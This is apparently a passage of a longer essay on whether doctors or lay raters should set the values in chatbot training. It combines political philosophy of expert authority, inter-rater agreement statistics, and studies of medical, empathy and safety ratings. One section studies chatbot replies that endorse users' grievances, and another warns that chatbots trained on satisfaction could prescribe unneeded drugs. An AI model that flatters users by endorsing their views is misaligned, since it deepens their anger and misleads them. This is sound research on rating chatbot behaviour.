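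He doubts that any group's claim to know best could pass this test. Even educated people, perhaps the strongest candidates, may share some other trait that distorts their moral judgment. Researchers now know to control for race, class, gender and religion, but earlier generations didn't, and a reasonable citizen could suspect that something else remains undiscovered. A patient could suspect the same of doctors.

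Estlund still cares about the quality of decisions. If fairness were all that mattered, he argues, a coin toss would do as well as an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks the jury made a mistake still shouldn't release the prisoner, partly because trials tend to get the right answer. Even a wrong verdict has moral force, because it came from a procedure that does better than chance. In Cato Unbound's *Knowing and Ruling* (2006), he adds that people who think and talk together can do better than chance without first dividing themselves into those who know and those who don't.

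#### Caplan's reply

Caplan had argued that voters hold systematically biased beliefs about economics. In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he replied that majorities boss people around too, so a panel of economists that stops voters from imposing a tariff protects consumers from the majority. He also argued that if it is arrogant to boss others around because you know better, it is even more arrogant to do so when you don't.

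Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* that a majority bosses people just as a panel would. He thought some people have a satisfactory answer to "What makes you boss?", but that "because I know best" isn't one. In Cato Unbound's *Democratic Authority Within Limits* (2006), he also accepted limits on majorities, writing that they may not boil anyone in oil. He claimed only that nobody may always overrule a majority simply because it is mistaken.

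Caplan challenged Estlund's use of the word "reasonable". In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he called the average American's economic views at least moderately crazy and vicious, and asked how wrong a majority could be before it lost its right to rule. If "reasonable" just means "popular", Estlund has assumed that the majority should win. This is a serious difficulty, and as Viehoff notes, other critics also doubt that there is a principled way to separate qualified from unqualified views.

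Caplan's objection weakens Estlund's positive proposal more than it weakens his attack on the third premise. Showing that majorities also need a justification doesn't provide one for experts. But if doctors have no automatic right to impose their values on users, Caplan's objection implies that lay raters don't either, so AI developers can't solve the problem just by replacing doctors with a crowd of lay raters.

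The comparison with government is limited because a state can imprison people who disobey, while someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it. Chatbot users therefore have a weaker claim than citizens do to a justification that every reasonable person could accept. But inferring a right to decide from superior knowledge is no more valid for chatbots than for states.

### Authority as a service

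The strongest defence of a link between expertise and authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that authorities must serve the people under them. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- **Normal justification:** People will conform better to the reasons that already apply to them if they let the authority's commands guide them than if they don't.
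- **Independence:** On the matter in question, it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.
- **Dependence:** The authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to those people.

A legitimate command replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons against obeying, rather than adding one more reason to weigh. Suppose a parent makes the right decision about fevers 70% of the time and a doctor does so 90% of the time. If the parent follows the doctor only when she agrees with him, she will do what she would have done anyway and still be right 70% of the time. To benefit from his skill, she has to follow him even when she thinks he is wrong.

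Viehoff gives a case in which this argument works. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack. Another passenger is a doctor, but he can't perform the resuscitation himself, so he tells you what to do. You have a duty to help, and the best way to fulfil it is to follow his instructions. You ought to press where he tells you because he tells you to. His medical knowledge gives him practical authority over you for a few minutes. He doesn't need to be any better than you at judging whether the life is worth saving, because you already have a duty to help.

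The dependence condition makes this harder to extend to value-laden ratings. Ana's reasons include her career, so an oncologist who wants to serve her must give her career the weight it has in her life. A doctor who rates an answer for thousands of unknown users can't do that for each of them. If she uses her own weights instead, she will serve the users who share them.

#### Where deciding for oneself matters more

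Raz's independence condition limits even a perfectly reliable authority. He thinks people partly create their own moral world through the projects, commitments and relationships they choose, so having someone else choose for them, even correctly, would defeat the purpose of choosing. Viehoff mentions romantic choices as an example. A matchmaker with an excellent record might find you a better husband than you would, but that doesn't give her the authority to tell you whom to marry.

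Some medical choices are similar. The man with heart failure who wants no more hospital stays may be choosing badly even by his own standards, and a doctor who has watched many people die might predict more accurately than he can which death he would prefer. The decision should plausibly still be his. But hardly anyone needs to work out their own antibiotic dose to be in charge of their own life.

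Raz gives consent a much smaller role than Estlund does. In Kirby's account, consent can legitimize an authority that falls just short of serving its subjects well enough, but it generally can't legitimize a bad one.

Raz also holds that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, since they can't reliably benefit from one they can't identify. Kirby argues that this requirement conflicts with another part of Raz's philosophy, which allows governments to act on true values that their citizens reject. The requirement is also a problem for AI developers, because a parent who asks a chatbot about a fever usually has no idea who rated its answers or how those raters weighed a missed emergency against a needless trip.

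### Why good advice isn't a command

The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks Raz bases authority on the wrong thing. Suppose you have good reasons to save for retirement, and a financial expert tells you how. Darwall argues that she has no authority over you, even if you would do best by treating her instructions as binding. You may be foolish to ignore her, but she can't demand that you obey or hold you to account for refusing. His slogan is "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable," where a preemptive reason is one that replaces your other reasons, as Raz thinks a legitimate command does.

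According to Fabienne Peter (2019) in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, Raz conceded that expertise alone doesn't create practical authority, but thought it could do so in combination with something else, such as a need for people to coordinate. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) criticises Raz on different grounds, arguing that the tendency of democratic decisions to be sound can't fully explain their authority.

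Peter tries to explain what turns advice into a command, using a distinction from the philosopher David Enoch. If I remind you that today is your grandmother's birthday, I point out a reason you already had to call her. If I step onto a crossing, I change the situation, and your standing reason to stop for pedestrians now requires you to brake. The retirement adviser only points out reasons. An authority that tells everyone to drive on the left changes the situation, because drivers need to keep to the same side and the directive settles which one. Peter concludes that experts can have practical authority when their directives activate a reason in this way.

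She rejects Darwall's view that expertise is never a proper basis for authority. She argues that because we blame people for believing things against the evidence, we can also hold them to account for ignoring what the evidence shows they should do. But she thinks expertise often can't settle political questions such as abortion and climate policy, because they involve facts and values that are hard to establish. When experts validly contest one another's claims, legitimacy must come from another source. For example, two people in a dispute can appoint an arbitrator and hold each other to the result without believing the arbitrator will discover who was right.

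Most preference judgments resemble the retirement adviser's advice. A doctor's choice of answer B may reveal good reasons to keep a child at home, but it doesn't create new ones. Unlike the doctor, the developer has to settle on an answer, because the chatbot must say something to the parent. Appointing the doctor as a kind of arbitrator could be a fair way to do this. Her authority would then come from an appointment that the affected people could accept, and her knowledge would be one reason to appoint her.

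#### Finding the right expert

Viehoff offers a different objection, which applies even if Raz is right about what justifies authority. If you follow an expert to make up for your own unreliability, you must be better at finding the expert than at answering the question.

Suppose again that the parent is right 70% of the time and a real doctor 90%, and that an impostor is right 50% of the time. If the parent picks the real doctor with probability q, then:

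P(right decision) = 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

This is more than 0.7 only if q is more than 0.5. A parent who can't pick out the true expert of the two more reliably than a coin toss therefore gains nothing from deferring.

Finding a technical expert can be much easier than doing the expert's work. You can tell whether a shoe fits without knowing how to make one, and you can compare how many patients two doctors have cured. But to check somebody's record on moral questions, you have to use your own moral judgment, which you were hoping to improve. People with different values will therefore tend to identify different experts. Political authority requires most citizens to converge on the same expert, so Viehoff concludes that expertise can't support political authority in a society with many moral outlooks. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer has a version of this problem, though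 one that adapts to its users might avoid some of it.

People could instead follow anyone with a visible mark of authority, without asking what it indicates. Viehoff expects this to go wrong in politics. If the mark brings money and admiration, people will acquire it without the skill it used to indicate, and followers who never knew why they were following won't notice.

Viehoff also distinguishes the claim that people must obey someone because she is an expert from the claim that an expert should fill a position whose authority has some other source. He denies that experts have a right to such positions, but he thinks their reliability is a legitimate reason to choose them. A hospital can prefer a skilled surgeon as its medical director, but the staff follow her instructions because she is the director. Similarly, a developer can have excellent reasons to hire doctors as raters, but it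 can't justify its own right to choose a chatbot's values by pointing to their degrees.

### When deference makes sense

An expert's verdict can deserve deference even when it depends partly on values. The case for deferring is strongest when the people affected share the expert's goals, have evidence that she is reliable, and have agreed to let her decide.

Shared goals need to include some agreement about trade-offs. The parent of the feverish child and the doctor both want the child to be well and want to avoid a pointless trip, which is enough to justify deferring to the doctor on many comparisons. An answer that recommends aspirin for a child's viral fever is worse than an otherwise identical answer that doesn't, however much someone values convenience. But when two answers differ mainly in how many needless trips they would cause for each emergency they catch, the doctor's verdict may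 depend on a ratio that the parent would not accept.

Fileva thinks lay people mostly have no way to check an expert's track record. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* raises a related worry, that someone who discounts an expert because of her financial interests may not be competent to judge how much those interests matter. A developer can check a doctor's track record more easily, by comparing her predictions about fevers with what happened to the patients. But good predictions are evidence of her skill with probabilities, and provide little evidence about her thresholds.

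A patient can sometimes build up evidence about a doctor's value judgments too. Viehoff observes that if you usually come to agree with someone's moral assessments once you have had time to think, you have a reason to trust her when you are in a hurry. *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts* describes a similar test. A patient who has often looked back and been glad she took her family doctor's advice has grounds to take it in an emergency. This supports that patient's deference to that doctor, but not deference to a stranger who rates answers for a training company.

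Consent can give someone the right to make a decision even if they have no expertise. A patient who is too tired to choose between two treatments can ask her doctor or her sister to choose. The doctor's knowledge may make the doctor a wiser choice, but either would get the right to decide from the patient. People also have to know that they are consenting. Estlund rejects John Locke's idea that people consent to a government just by enjoying its benefits, because they could then consent without realising it, and the point of requiring consent is to let them decide. For the same reason, a parent who finds a chatbot useful hasn't agreed to let its raters decide how many needless trips to hospital an early diagnosis is worth.

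## What agreement shows, and how experts compare with crowds

A developer who hires doctors to rate a chatbot's answers can rarely check their verdicts against what later happened to patients. The usual evidence that the doctors are reliable is inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often different raters give an item the same rating, or how close their ratings are. If two doctors working separately keep reaching the same verdict, they seem to be responding to something real in the answers.

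But raters sometimes agree by luck or because they learned the same rules. Two groups can also each agree among themselves while disagreeing with each other.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. For GDPval's experts it was 71%. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how often they would have agreed by chance.

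Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share we would expect if each rater kept her own approval rate but assigned her verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as we would expect by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

Suppose two doctors mark 200 answers as acceptable or unacceptable and agree on 75% of them. What this means depends on how many answers they approve:

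| | Each approves 50% | Each approves 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 75 answers | 145 answers |
| Both reject | 75 answers | 5 answers |
| They disagree | 50 answers | 50 answers |
| Agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.02 |

In the first case, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.25/0.50 = 0.50. In the second, it is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, so kappa is 0.005/0.255, or about 0.02. The second pair of doctors reject only 5 of the same answers, and 4.5 would be expected by chance. They agree so often because they both approve most answers, so their agreement gives a developer almost no reason to think they recognise the same bad ones.

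Kappa can also mislead, because a few answers can change it a great deal when rejections are rare. If the second pair had the same approval rates but agreed in rejecting 10 answers instead of 5, kappa would be 0.22.

This form of kappa treats all disagreements alike. That suits a yes-or-no question, but on a five-point scale, ratings of 4 and 5 differ much less than ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. In the common quadratic version, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

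Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with several kinds of scale, even if some raters skip some items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. One common version is the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from differences between the items:

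ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(error))

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.29 means that 29% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers, and the other 71% comes from differences between raters and random error.

Researchers often call a kappa above 0.60 "substantial" and one between 0.40 and 0.60 "moderate". In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) consider such labels arbitrary and compare each result with the agreement among experts on the same question.

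### Why raters disagree

Suppose two doctors give different scores to an answer that tells the parent of a feverish child to stay at home. One may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a sentence. One may mark more harshly, scoring every answer a point lower than the other does. Or they may have different standards, because one cares more about catching a rare emergency.

Slips are random, so they often disappear when the doctor rereads the answer, whereas harshness is consistent. If one doctor scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, they never give an answer the same score but always agree about which answer is better. Their percent agreement is zero, their scores are perfectly correlated, and the ICC is 0.77. Harshness doesn't matter if the developer asks only for comparisons, but it does if answers must reach a fixed pass mark. Different standards can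 reverse the order of two answers, as they did for the man with heart failure, and rescaling the scores won't fix this.

Slips and different standards both lower agreement, and the statistics above don't separate their effects. Asking the same person twice can tell us more. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. These percentages are all exact eighths, which suggests a very small sample, and some of the changes may have been changes of mind rather than slips. Still, we can hardly expect two experts to agree perfectly if each doesn't always repeat their own scores.

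The experts' stated criteria didn't fully explain their scores. Lin and colleagues tested how well a small language model could predict each expert's scores from information about the expert's background. Adding the stated criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts.

Raters' verdicts also depend on how the question is asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged pairs of chatbot answers both by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5 and by choosing the better one. Two students agreed on the better answer 54% of the time when it was inferred from their scores and 59% of the time when they chose it directly. The same student's choices matched across the two formats only 60% of the time, so students contradicted themselves across formats about as often as they disagreed with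 each other.

The format also affected which pairs the students disagreed about most, with little overlap between the two formats. When Dsouza and Kovatchev replaced the students with language models, the models tended to agree with one another more than the students had. The models matched the students moderately well on which answer was better, but poorly on how much better it was. None of these raters were experts, and the lawyers in JudgmentBench did much better with comparisons than with rubric scores, so the effect of format probably depends on the task.

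### What more raters can't fix

Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of slips. If individual scores for an answer have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent raters has a standard error of s/√n. Averaging doesn't remove a difference between the average expert and the average affected person. If that gap is g, the expected squared distance between the experts' average and the affected people's true average is:

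s²/n + g²

Suppose doctors in general would give the stay-at-home answer 4 out of 5, parents in general would give it 3, and s is 1. With four doctors, the expected squared distance from the parents' rating is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. With 100 doctors, it is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. The larger sample gives the developer a precise estimate of what doctors think, but that estimate is still about one point away from what parents think.

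If parents score the answer lower than doctors do only because they overestimate how dangerous fevers are, the developer should follow the doctors. But the scores alone don't show whether the two groups disagree about facts or values.

### How raters come to agree

A developer can raise agreement by choosing similar raters. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, used two clinically trained raters from the same university's counselling programme. They had probably learned similar ideas about good support.

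Choosing which items to keep has a similar effect. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the answers on which two students' scores were at least three points apart, weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70. They removed only about a tenth of the answers, but these may include the ones on which people's values differ most.

Training raises agreement too. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes chatbot conversations that in-house safety experts labelled. These experts also write the guidelines for other raters. Raters who learn such guidelines well will agree more with the experts and with one another, whether or not the guidelines are right about what is safe.

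Narrow questions can also produce high agreement. Kumar and colleagues had three communication experts rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The experts agreed closely on whether a reply gave practical advice (a median weighted kappa of 0.77) or explored the other person's experiences (0.76). They agreed much less on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29). A developer who asked only about advice could get high agreement but would learn little about whether the replies communicated understanding.

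These steps are often sensible, since a vague question produces confusion as well as honest disagreement. But agreement that comes from shared training mainly shows that the raters learned the same standard.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows that raters can agree with each other much more than they agree with the people they are supposed to represent. Five language models and three people per item scored answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the average correlation was 0.356 between two models and 0.357 between two people. Judged by internal agreement alone, the models were as reliable as the people, but the correlation between a model and a person was only 0.207. On a criterion that raters could check against the requirements of the task, the correlation between a model and a person was 0.418, much closer to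 the 0.474 between two people.

Doctors could agree with one another as much as patients do and still differ from patients. Checking for this requires comparing experts with each other, lay people with each other, and experts with lay people. The last comparison shows whether experts can stand in for lay people, and a developer who reports only the first leaves it out.

Low agreement is easier to interpret. If two doctors disagree about which answer is better, at most one of them can be right by any single standard, so one doctor's judgment is weak evidence on that question.

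### Where the answer can be checked

Experts have the strongest claim when a question has an answer that someone could look up or test. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 lay people read accurate and inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot about complaints such as chest pain, rashes and a child's high fever. Between 62% and 87% recognised each accurate answer as accurate. They did worse with some of the inaccurate ones. Only 42% rejected one inaccurate answer about chest pain, while 31% were neutral and 27% believed it was accurate. If these ratings had been used to train a chatbot, more than half would not have counted against that answer.

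Lay people may also trust chatbots too much. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an MIT study in which patients often trusted medical advice from AI more than that from clinicians, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong.

Patients can also err in the other direction. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 text consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China, and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Three other oncologists and 20 cancer patients then rated both sets of replies. In consultations about treatment decisions, the oncologists rated 96.9% of GPT-4's replies and 98.0% of the physicians' replies as fully accurate. Patients found 51% of GPT-4's replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the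 physicians'. Trust and accuracy are different measures, but a patient who judged accuracy by trust would have greatly overestimated the difference in accuracy between GPT-4 and the physicians.

The two groups can disagree even about accuracy. For *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 263 questions and answers from a Chinese book for people with inflammatory bowel disease. Three specialists and three patients compared the book's answers with ChatGPT's without being told which was which. The specialists thought the book was more accurate, and the patients thought ChatGPT was. Accuracy is a factual matter, which is a reason to trust the specialists more, but all three were co-authors, and the researchers required only the patients not to have read the book.

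All six raters preferred the same answer on just 29 of the 263 questions. Random choices would produce about eight such cases. The groups did agree that ChatGPT's answers were more complete. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports similar results from many other comparisons of chatbots with physicians.

Crowds and experts don't necessarily find the same questions easy, even when everyone can see the evidence. In the conversations that Kumar and colleagues studied, how much experts agreed with each other on a question did little to predict how well the crowd agreed with them (a correlation of 0.17). It was a much better predictor of how well language models agreed with them (0.67). On questions with clear evidence in the text, a developer may therefore be able to replace some expert ratings with a model's, though that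 doesn't make the experts' criteria right.

### Where the answer can't be checked

Empathy is a good test case, because both clinicians and patients have some claim to recognise it. In the study by Bai and colleagues, they reached opposite conclusions. The table shows how many replies each group rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy:

| Consultation | Raters | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
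|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Making treatment decisions | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Making treatment decisions | Patients | 70% | 17% |

An oncologist may recognise the phrases that communication courses teach, but a cancer patient probably knows more about how a reply feels to someone with cancer. Only 20 patients gave ratings, and they were rating replies to other people. Still, if the developer wants patients to feel understood, the oncologists' ratings would have misled it.

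Other studies partly support this pattern. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers 4.49 for empathy on average and those of a panel of human experts 3.07. The bowel specialists saw no difference in empathy between the book and ChatGPT, while the patients found the book more empathetic.

The pattern isn't universal. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a large online sample rated chatbot replies as more empathetic than physicians' replies, as health professionals had in an earlier study by Ayers and colleagues. Participants also gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, whether or not one had. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, three clinicians and three patients each rated four consultations with a simulated doctor, and each group found it empathetic in 10 of 12 ratings. Findings may vary because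 online volunteers and people with cancer want different things from a reply. Lay raters aren't the same as the people affected, so a developer who replaces doctors with crowdworkers may still not learn what patients think.

#### Safety ratings

"Safe" can mean that something follows a company's rules or that it is unlikely to cause harm. For the DICES dataset, 104 Americans of varied ages and ethnicities each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. An in-house expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The experts and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations, with only the experts seeing something unsafe in 30% and only the majority doing so in 4%.

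This doesn't necessarily mean that lay people miss dangers. Some of the questions concerned company policy, such as whether the chatbot had promoted a brand or a celebrity, and the people who write the policy have an obvious advantage on those. Taking a majority vote also hides many objections, since a third of the crowd's individual ratings were "unsafe". The researchers chose a mix of conversations labelled safe and unsafe, so 34% isn't an estimate of how often the groups would disagree about ordinary conversations.

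The difference was reversed for AI-generated images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 images along with the prompts that produced them. Raters trained in safety policy had already judged 24% of the same images unsafe by majority vote. These trained raters often rated images as safe that the more diverse group considered harmful because of bias or stereotypes. The two groups differed less about sexual and violent images.

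This result is also uncertain because the researchers favoured images that had divided the policy raters, and they counted the higher of each diverse rater's two scores, one for harm to themselves and one for harm to others. They had no information about the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether training or life experience explained the difference.

The diverse raters didn't agree with each other either, and their overall reliability was only 0.24. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 0.57 probability of seeing greater harm to themselves than a randomly chosen White rater did, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The formula for the gap between experts and affected people uses a single average for each group, which can hide disagreement within the group that matters just as much as the gap.

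#### General preferences

Most preference judgments concern an answer's overall quality. MultiPref, a public dataset, has 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each pair. Agreement is low; *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the experts with the crowd. The two experts rating each response pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups still gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Some of this is noise, because two different pairs of experts would sometimes disagree as well. The overall verdict also combines helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so the figures don't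 show how often the experts caught an error that the crowd missed.

Experts and crowdworkers produced the same final ranking of the six models in MultiPref. Jha warns against finding this reassuring, because the models' scores were fairly far apart. He estimates that if ten models were spread evenly over the same range, switching from experts to crowdworkers would have an 86% chance of changing at least one model's rank. Reward models learn from individual judgments, so a stable ranking doesn't show that experts and crowds would train the same chatbot. Jha didn't train any reward models, but he tested three language models as judges. All three agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

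### When people prefer answers that may harm them

The best argument for relying on experts, even on value-laden questions, is that people can like an answer without noticing what is wrong with it. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) asked people in urban India to choose between two chatbots, Verity and Max. Verity seemed less useful because it refused to prescribe medicine, and some participants saw little value in a consultation without a prescription. Only 54% preferred Max, which isn't clearly different from an even split. But a developer who trains a chatbot to satisfy people like these could end up with one that prescribes drugs patients don't need.

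Chi and colleagues examined a subtler problem. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It replied to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers rated the replies for three kinds of behaviour:

- **Soothe:** comforting the person and treating their feelings as understandable.
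- **Reframe:** offering another way to see the situation.
- **Endorse:** agreeing with the person's explanation of events or their moral judgment of others.

The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the default. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Someone convinced that their sister meant to humiliate them might enjoy hearing a chatbot agree, but become angrier and less open to other explanations.

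Two clinically trained raters judged 60 of the replies, and 94 American adults rated a pool of 90 that included them. The researchers had deliberately included replies with both high and low levels of endorsement, so that agreement wouldn't depend on a few rare cases. The experts agreed much more than the lay raters did:

| | Agreement between experts (weighted kappa) | Agreement between lay raters (ICC) | Expert-confirmed cases found by lay majority |
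|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

Kappa with quadratic weights behaves much like the ICC, so the first two columns can be roughly compared. The last column covers cases where both experts marked a behaviour as present. For endorsement there were 30 such cases, and the lay majority found 18 of them. Yet lay raters gave all three versions of the chatbot almost the same helpfulness score, between 2.73 and 2.87 out of 4.

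This is a serious problem for any developer who wants to let users' preferences decide everything, because a preference that depends on overlooking something is poor evidence of what a person values. Many of the lay raters hadn't noticed the endorsement, even though the researchers had asked them to look for it, so the group's preference didn't come from weighing its benefits against its risks.

But the study doesn't show that the experts should decide how much endorsement is right. They agreed only moderately about where it occurred, and with so few replies, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The researchers also didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they accept that it can be appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly.

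Researchers could separate the experts' knowledge from their values by showing non-experts which replies endorse the writer's view, explaining the likely effects, and asking them to choose again. If they changed their minds, they would have been missing something the experts knew. Any remaining disagreement could be about values.

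## Disagreement among doctors

A developer who lets doctors decide which answers are better must also decide what to do when the doctors disagree. Two studies from 2026 seem to explain such disagreements in opposite ways. In one, three psychiatrists rated the same answers very differently, apparently because each had a settled view of what a chatbot should do. In the other, which covered 186 physicians, knowing who had given a grade barely helped the researchers predict it.

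### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied mental health, where a bad answer can contribute to a death. They invented messages from users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, heavy drinking and ADHD, and varied how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one drinker complains that the hangovers are getting worse, while another mentions only that an after-work routine has become more elaborate.

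Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 360 answers in total. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and practising on other answers. Each then independently rated all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

The table shows each psychiatrist's average rating, along with the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater.

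| Factor | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
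| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.40 poor, and all eight factors fell below it. Some studies of medical AI report much higher figures, but these often describe the average of several raters. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the averaged ratings of five experts had ICCs between 0.75 and 0.94. If k raters' average has a reliability of R, the reliability of a single rater is:

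R / (k − (k − 1)R)

For one expert, the range is therefore about 0.37 to 0.76, which is still better than the psychiatrists managed. The experts agreed most about diagnosis and least about instructions for taking medicine.

The psychiatrists had low agreement on correctness, even though it sounds like a factual matter, perhaps because their scale required them to judge how much an error mattered as well as whether it was there. The scale reserved the lowest score for false statements that directly risk harm and allowed a middling score for errors with little effect on the user's decisions. By comparison, ten physicians who judged whether answers were correct in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reached an average kappa of 0.61.

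The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about ADHD. Ratings were on average 0.60 points from the median of the three ratings for suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. (Ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67.) The difference of 0.14 is small, and its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.26. But seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm, where a developer most needs reliable ratings.

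### The missing disclaimer

The raters agreed least on boundaries, the factor that covers how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. In a later interview, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Psychiatrist A accepted answers that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

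Both psychiatrists could see whether an answer contained the reminder, but they disagreed about whether it needed one. C's reason was partly factual, since a chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or whom else they can consult. But A could accept that and still think a referral was enough.

The rubric widened the gap. It gave a 2 to an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 to an answer that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a therapist, avoids diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C seems to have based the scores for such answers on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral.

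The researchers could instead have asked separately whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help when needed. A and C would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but that disagreement would have affected the weight given to each question rather than the ratings.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which is worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But a steady difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. Suppose one doctor gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. Their ratings of the same answer always differ by two points, while two ratings drawn at random from the whole set differ only about half the time, because the other pairs come from the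 same doctor. Disagreement about the same answer therefore exceeds disagreement overall, which makes alpha about −1, although the doctors never rank two answers in opposite orders.

With a pass mark of 3 for boundaries, C would reject at least 92% of the answers. In direct comparisons on boundaries, C would have no preference between most pairs, so A and B would decide those results.

### Three outlooks and their average

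From the interviews, Jafari and colleagues concluded that the psychiatrists had three different outlooks:

- **Safety first:** A asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that avoided active harm even if they offered little therapeutic help.
- **Engagement:** B asked whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe answer could fail by being so cold that the user closes the chat and doesn't try again.
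- **Cultural context:** C thought that an answer suited to one community could be wrong for another, and wanted chatbots to be open about their limits because they can't see who is reading.

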